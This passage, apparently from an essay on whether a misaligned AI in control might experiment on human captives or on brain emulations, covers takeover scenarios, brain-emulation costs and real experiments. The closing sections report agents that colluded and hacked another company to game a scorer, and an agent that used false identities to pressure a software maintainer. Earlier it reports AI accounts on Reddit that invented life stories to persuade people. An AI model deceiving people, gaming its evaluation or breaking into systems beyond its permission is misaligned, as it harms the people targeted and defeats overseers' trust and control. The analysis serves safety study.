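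Animals would help only partly. Mice are born after about three weeks and can soon learn a maze, but they never learn to talk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 IQ points in people, an experimenter would need about 55 children in each of two groups. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 880 in each group. Either experiment would last nearly seven years from conception to the test, and an effect that appeared only at age 40 would take decades longer to find.

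Ageing raises the same problem. In 2009 American researchers reported that mice given the drug rapamycin from late in life lived roughly a tenth longer. A similar trial in people could take decades. Scientists can estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but they have not shown that lowering this estimate with a drug makes people live longer.

These answers would be most useful to an AI that planned to raise people for centuries, and such an AI would have living people to study.

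### Are the limits permanent?

Many researchers think a shortage of data limits virtual cells. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, said in April that an accurate model of the cell had become conceivable but would need "orders of magnitude more data". Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) says that the organisation and partners including the US government are committing $1.8 billion to the effort. They plan to measure how cells of many more types respond to interventions, the kind of data that helped most in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests.

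AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is an encouraging precedent. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Many biologists now consult its predictions before they try to measure a structure. A superintelligence with robotic laboratories could collect data on cells far faster than people do. It might use that data to build models of organs and then of whole bodies, and no known law of biology rules out an accurate model of a body.

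The case for a lasting limit is that it would be hard to know whether the model was right. If an interaction happens only between organs, data from separate cells may never reveal it, however much the AI has. The AI would have to check its model against whole bodies, and an error like the one in the TGN1412 tests might show up only when a real person took the drug. Slow processes are harder still, because a computer can simulate 40 years of ageing in an hour only if its model already contains the causes of ageing. If a brain emulation were accurate enough to replace a child in the valproate study, it might also be able to suffer as the child could.

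The limits on predicting how single cells behave look temporary. The limits on predicting how whole bodies behave will probably last longer, but the AI could check many of its predictions without hurting anyone, using old hospital records or blood samples from people living ordinary lives. It would have the most use for captives soon after a takeover, when its substitutes for living subjects were still no better than the ones people had left it. A study of ageing that began then might still be running when a better model made it unnecessary, unless the AI needed the study's results to check the model.

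## Detailed simulations of people and whether they could suffer

If a misaligned AI replaced its captives with computer models of people, any models detailed enough to be conscious could suffer instead, and there could be far more of them than there were captives.

### Mind crime

Bostrom described this kind of harm, which he calls mind crime, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, gives his main example, in which an AI simulates people within its own computations to understand human psychology. The more closely the simulations match real people, the more the AI can learn from them, and at some level of detail they may become conscious. The AI puts them in many situations to see how they react, then deletes them when it has nothing more to learn from them.

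Sotala and Gloor extend the argument to the whole history of life. An AI might simulate evolution on Earth for scientific reasons, or to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations. It might also want to locate the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. A detailed simulation could repeat the suffering of both wild animals and people. Animals with backbones have existed for about 500 million years and modern humans for about 300,000, so people would appear in less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that history.

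A commentary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET on Bostrom's book treats mind crime as less important than the ways a superintelligence could harm people outside the computer. But it accepts that torturing or deleting conscious simulated beings could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in the real world.

### Yudkowsky's test

*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that even a well-meaning AI could accidentally create conscious models of people. It compares predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers predicted orbits using cycles that looked nothing like the real solar system, but later ones got much better results by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. Similarly, the most accurate model of a man might be a simplified version of him that thinks. If asked whether it was conscious, this model would say yes for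 much the same reasons he would. An AI might try trillions of such models and discard the ones that made wrong predictions.

Yudkowsky proposes a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person, but it may return 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore proves that the model is not a person, but a model that scores 1 may or may not be one. Designers could use several of these tests, and a 0 from any one of them would be enough to show that a model is not a person.

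A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition, but it would stop the AI from running any model. Yudkowsky admits he has no useful test. Asking the AI to invent one would be risky, because it might simulate conscious beings while working out what consciousness is. And a misaligned AI would have no reason to use such a test unless it cared at least slightly about the beings it might create.

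### When a crude model is enough

Most questions about people can be answered without simulating a complete mind. To find out how long a crowd would take to leave a stadium, an AI could represent each person by a position, a walking speed and a preferred exit. Adding childhood memories would use more computing power and hardly change the answer. Alexander expects an AI to choose crude simulations for this reason. Behavioural models such as Centaur already predict many choices without modelling a brain.

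Even a model of a brain can leave out most of what goes on inside one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of nearly the whole fruit-fly brain that Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, published with others in 2024. It treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections between neurons, to match what was known about feeding. Of the model's 164 predictions, which were mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were correct.

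A crude model of a whole person might still be conscious. Yudkowsky argues that leaving some details abstract would not rule this out, because the abstract parts would still interact with the rest of the model. The essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that even a novelist's idea of a character can be detailed enough to be conscious. This is hard to believe, since the novelist's own mind does the character's thinking, but nobody knows how little detail would be enough. Neither argument gives much reason to worry about the people in the stadium model.

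Crude models are also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. They call this a simulation, because it matches a person's outputs but may not have the same internal causes. An emulation, in their terms, behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. An emulation would be most useful to an AI for answering questions that might otherwise require captives.

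### Can a computation be conscious?

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. Pain, for example, is a state caused by injury that makes a creature cry out and avoid the cause in future. On this view, a computer that had a state with all the same causes and effects would be in pain. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, supports this view by imagining that someone replaces the neurons in a conscious brain, one by one, with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say which chip would end her experience. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says people are already machines, "robots made of robots made of robots". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also assumes that a suitably built AI could be conscious.

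Others think that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain or body. The philosopher John Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that feelings are closely connected with keeping a living body alive. Fear and hunger help an animal survive, while a program has no metabolism to maintain. People who hold this view can answer the argument about chips by saying that a chip that did everything a neuron does would have to release chemicals, respond to them and repair itself, so it might have to be a kind of living cell.

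Replacing neurons with chips is also different from running a program that calculates what the neurons would do. Baumann lists integrated information theory among the theories that allow artificial consciousness. But the theory's leading supporters think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly, because its parts affect one another in the wrong way. They do accept that a machine with a different physical structure could be conscious.

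Asking an emulation whether it can suffer would not settle the question. If a person says she is conscious, a faithful copy of her would say the same, whether or not it felt anything. An unconscious copy would therefore be just as useful for predicting what she would do, and an AI indifferent to suffering would not need to know whether its copy was conscious. Someone who cared about suffering would have to decide how to treat emulations without knowing whether they could suffer. If there were a one in ten chance that they could, and an AI ran painful experiments on a million of them, the expected number suffering would be 100,000, though in fact either all of them would suffer or none would.

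### The state of brain emulation

Researchers have complete maps of some very small nervous systems. These maps, called connectomes, show which neurons connect to which. The table gives the position in late 2025, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers had mapped | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | About ten individuals | Crawl and react to simple signals |
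| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and one male's whole central nervous system | Predict activity during feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing unfinished | Reproduce some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Imitate small pieces of cortex |
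| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Run simplified networks of nearly human size, to test computers |

Work on flies has continued. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome to control a simulated body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from an untrained model that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome onto one reprogrammable chip. That connectome has 166,700 neurons, and a human brain has about half a million times as many.

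The roundworm shows that a map of a brain's connections, called a connectome, isn't enough to simulate the brain. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm can do with its 300 neurons. In 2023 a team used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

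Emulating a human brain would require a much larger map than the fly connectome. People spent 19 minutes per neuron checking the fly map, and at that rate checking a human one would take about 14 million working years. The images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes before compression. An AI could automate the checking, and it could work on a chemically preserved dead brain for as long as it needed.

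Recording a living brain is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to distinguish individual signals. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and in people they can record only small areas during medical treatment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make complete recordings of mammal brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Most brain models leave out chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and many leave out how a brain changes as it learns. Researchers don't know which of these details an emulation needs, and they have no standard test of its accuracy.

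### Living brains as a source of data

An AI might need living people to build the emulations that would replace them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how researchers record a living animal's brain activity, then remove the brain and cut it into very thin slices. They also note that recordings alone often don't show how a model's parts should affect one another, so researchers have to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. Doing this throughout a human brain would probably involve opening the skull, and the person would have to be dead before the brain could be sliced.

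Zanichelli and colleagues instead recommend learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. An AI could do most of this work with flies, fish, mice and preserved human brains. But rules that worked for mice might fail for some features of human brains, so the AI would need at least a few living people to check them. The tests could be harmless, such as comparing an emulation's answers with those of the person it copied, but only if the AI could scan her brain without killing her. Otherwise, it would have to record her answers before she died.

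### Power used by captives and emulations

A captive's food supplies about 100 watts, and 20 kilowatts would generously cover all her needs. The computing power an emulation needs depends on how detailed it is. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 million calculations a second and 15 kilobytes of memory if the neuron is modeled as a single point, or 4 million calculations a second and 30 kilobytes if it is divided into five parts. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 calculations a second.

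Memory would be the bigger problem. A model of the brain's 86 billion neurons, at 15 to 30 kilobytes each, would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current AI chip, holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips just to store the model.

Other estimates cover a much wider range. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 calculations a second would probably be enough to do the same tasks as a human brain, given the right software. In 2008 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg estimated 10^22 for a model that follows electrical activity through the branches of every neuron. The table assumes that each chip does 10^15 calculations a second and uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling:

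| Model | Chips | Power | Captives who could live on the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a brain's tasks without copying a brain | 1 | 2 kilowatts | A tenth of one |
| Treats each neuron as a point | 4,500 | 9 megawatts | 450 |
| Divides each neuron into five parts | 9,000 | 18 megawatts | 900 |
| Follows activity through every branch | 10 million | 20 gigawatts | 1 million |

These figures are rough, and they favour computers. Chips seldom reach their full speed, detailed models need more precise arithmetic than the assumed speed allows for, and the table leaves out the simulated body and surroundings. Even so, only the crudest model uses less power than keeping a captive, and it still uses 20 times the power her food supplies. On current chips, an AI would save power by using crude models where they were accurate enough, and captives for questions that would otherwise need a detailed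 copy of a brain.

More efficient hardware could change that ranking. A real brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a millionth of the power in the five-part estimate, so hardware much more efficient than today's is physically possible. If an AI made its chips 900 times as efficient, running the five-part emulation would take no more power than keeping a captive.

### Copying, resetting and speeding up

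With emulations, the AI could also answer a question using fewer subjects. Unlike an experimenter with living people, it could make two identical copies of a subject, treat only one, and compare the two. If everything else were the same, any difference would come from the treatment.

To test the compound that might lower a child's IQ by 2 points, the AI would need about 1,760 living children, because children's scores vary so much for other reasons. At 20 kilowatts each, they would use about 35 megawatts, while two copies of the five-part emulation would use 36 megawatts. But one pair of emulations would show the effect on only one child, and the AI would want to test others in case they reacted differently. It would also need an emulation that could grow up and respond to chemicals as a real child does, which no current model can do.

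An emulation that ran 100 times faster than real time could finish a seven-year trial in under a month. It would need about 100 times the power for a hundredth of the time, so the total energy would be about the same. The chips would also have to exchange signals 100 times faster, and Zanichelli and colleagues already regard moving data between chips as a major obstacle for large brain models.

The AI could reset an emulation to its original state after every test, so that no injuries or memories affected the next one. If the emulation were conscious, running a one-day experiment 10,000 times would create about 27 years of experience from a scan of one person. The AI would have to save living captives for the most important experiments, because each replacement would take years to grow up, but it could run a painful experiment on an emulation whenever the answer was worth the electricity.

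## AI systems that have already run experiments on people

Anyone with a large website can run experiments on real people, which nobody can yet do with emulated people. AI systems have begun to take part in experiments on real people. In most cases, human researchers chose the question and used AI to carry out the work. Some newer systems choose their own hypotheses, and in 2026 AI agents sought information that nobody had asked them to find.

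### Facebook's experiment on moods

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw to test whether moods spread between friends online. Its software already chose which of their friends' posts to show people, and the researchers made it leave out some positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively and more negatively. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

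People made all the decisions in this experiment, and the software carried them out. The researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's terms as consent, but the users did not know about the experiment. PNAS later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* to the article because of questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the American rules on consent for government-funded research.

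People who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The researchers counted words, so they could not tell whether anyone felt worse or was only matching their friends' tone. By the standard formula, an experimenter would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. An experimenter with 10,000 captives would probably have missed it, while Facebook found it without recruiting, paying or housing anyone.

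### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds can award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could persuade people there by having language models write comments, which the researchers posted from invented accounts. According to the technology site The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

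The AI made up life stories to support its arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that it posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its argument to them. The human researchers chose the forum, the question and the design, and said they had checked every comment before posting it.

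None of the posters had agreed to take part. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million members in April 2025 (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The university had warned the lead researcher but at first stood by its approval of the study (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). In an early draft, the researchers claimed that the AI accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, but this claim was never peer reviewed.

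Dataconomy (2025) reports that no member of the forum raised the alarm during the experiment. But Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media story copied on the website Administrata. An AI that controlled Reddit would also control these filters.

The moderators said they did not object to research in general. They cited as acceptable an OpenAI study of persuasion that used an archive of the forum's old discussions. The archive substituted for live subjects, though it could not show how a poster would have replied to a new argument.

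### Persuasion experiments with consent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, most of them with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The participants had agreed to be in a study, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers, who worked mainly at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, designed the experiments and told the AI what strategy to use. They let a group of championship debaters vote on which policies to argue about.

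In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI moved them about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Championship debaters moved them 8 points and members of the public 5. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

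Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered when asked again. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations.

This is better evidence than the deltas on Reddit, because the researchers assigned people at random and measured their opinions before and after. But the participants had all consented, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would never sign up for such conversations might respond differently. An AI that wanted natural reactions would have a reason to hide the experiment from its subjects, which would be hard to do in a laboratory.

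The AI was persuasive mainly because it made so many factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people were poor at noticing when their partner made things up. An AI that needed subjects might therefore talk people into volunteering instead of holding them by force, though anyone who agreed because of a lie would not have given informed consent. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could talk people into something painful or dangerous.

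### Studies designed by AI

In the experiments on Facebook, on Reddit and by Hackenburg and colleagues, people decided what to investigate. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Virtuous Machines*, describes a system that made many of those decisions itself. More than 50 AI agents, built on publicly available language models, shared the work of reading earlier research, choosing a hypothesis, planning the study and working out how many participants it needed. After the study, they analysed the data and wrote the paper.

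Researchers limited the system to two tasks and a questionnaire, which covered visual memory, rotating shapes in the mind and the vividness of mental images, and they obtained approval from an ethics committee. The system set up the study on a website that pays people to take part in research, but a person pressed the button to start it, and two experimenters watched for messages from participants. Wehr and colleagues say that the system could have launched the study with a single command, so it would have worked without the human oversight they chose to have.

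The system recruited 288 volunteers, 277 of whom provided usable data, and wrote three papers from the same results. It mostly found no relationship between the things it measured. For example, people with a precise visual memory were no better than others at mentally rotating shapes. The third study was too small by the system's own calculation, which called for 566 participants. Experts who read the papers praised the statistics but found that the papers misdescribed theories and drew conclusions the data did not support. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system.

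Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost an average of $114, excluding participants, who cost about $4,500, or roughly $16 each. Shorter tasks can cost much less. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), an automated system runs two experiments in each cycle, one proposed for each of two rival theories. Participants consented and could withdraw, and most finished in six to eight minutes and were paid 80 cents. At that rate, 100 participants would cost $80 before the website's fees.

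The agents in *auto-psych* (2026) launch their own online survey experiments. In three series of experiments, they found theories that fitted people's answers better than theories generated from the scientific literature. The success of all these systems is evidence that AI can design studies of people, but not that it would choose to if left alone, because people gave the systems the job of finding theories.

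### Would an AI need to lock anyone up?

An AI in control of the world could run such experiments on a far larger scale, for example by wording a notice differently in every town. The subjects would feed and house themselves, and captivity would not distort their behaviour.

Harmful experiments don't always require confinement. The CIA drugged people as they went about their lives, and the men in the Tuskegee study lived at home. An AI that ran the waterworks could add a compound to the supply of some towns and compare the hospital records years later. The residents couldn't refuse, so they would be captive subjects in their own homes, even if they never found out. The ease of experimenting on the public therefore weakens the case for building a laboratory full of prisoners much more than the case for experimenting on people at all.

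A laboratory would still have some advantages. The AI could control what its subjects ate, take samples at any time and keep them from moving away partway through. These advantages matter most in studies of the body. The online experiments involved reading, writing and simple tasks, and apart from Facebook's week of altered posts, each session was short. They don't show how much an AI could learn about ageing or pregnancy without closer control over people.

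### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that work through a task over many steps, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human deciding that they should.

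Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Other reasons were to get the answers to particular problems or to get login details.

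The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Information about the scorer was therefore valuable to them, because they expected it to change what they did next. Some agents experimented on the scorer by deliberately ending their own attempts so that others could learn how it responded. They were experimenting on a computer program, and Greenblatt found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. But they were willing to break into another company's systems to get the information they wanted.

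The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company limited what they could examine. They judged the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote while working, which may leave out some causes of the agents' behaviour. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, so other systems might behave differently.

### An agent that put pressure on real people

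Later that month, an agent in a British test did try to deceive people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at a cybersecurity problem by seven models. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get a maintainer of a free software project to accept a harmful change. It looked up information about the project's maintainers, then used false identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas had spotted the danger and warned the maintainer. The student did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and began to doubt his own judgement when a second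 false identity joined in.

AISI's staff chose the test, but they did not tell the agent to deceive anyone or to leave real people alone. They gave it internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and in some attempts faulty instructions led the agent to think that the problem had no permitted solution. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test.

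Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own assessment in October 2026 and called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A belief that the test was fictional may have played a larger part in four other incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The company searched its records and found no other cases as serious as those four, but the search did not cover AISI's test.

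The agent in AISI's test gathered information about the maintainers because their approval would have helped it complete its task. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that it had any other reason, or that it was testing them to learn how people behave. It did not try to injure anyone, but its task was about computers and injuring someone would not have helped. The incident is therefore very weak evidence about what an agent would do if it needed information that it could get only from a human body.
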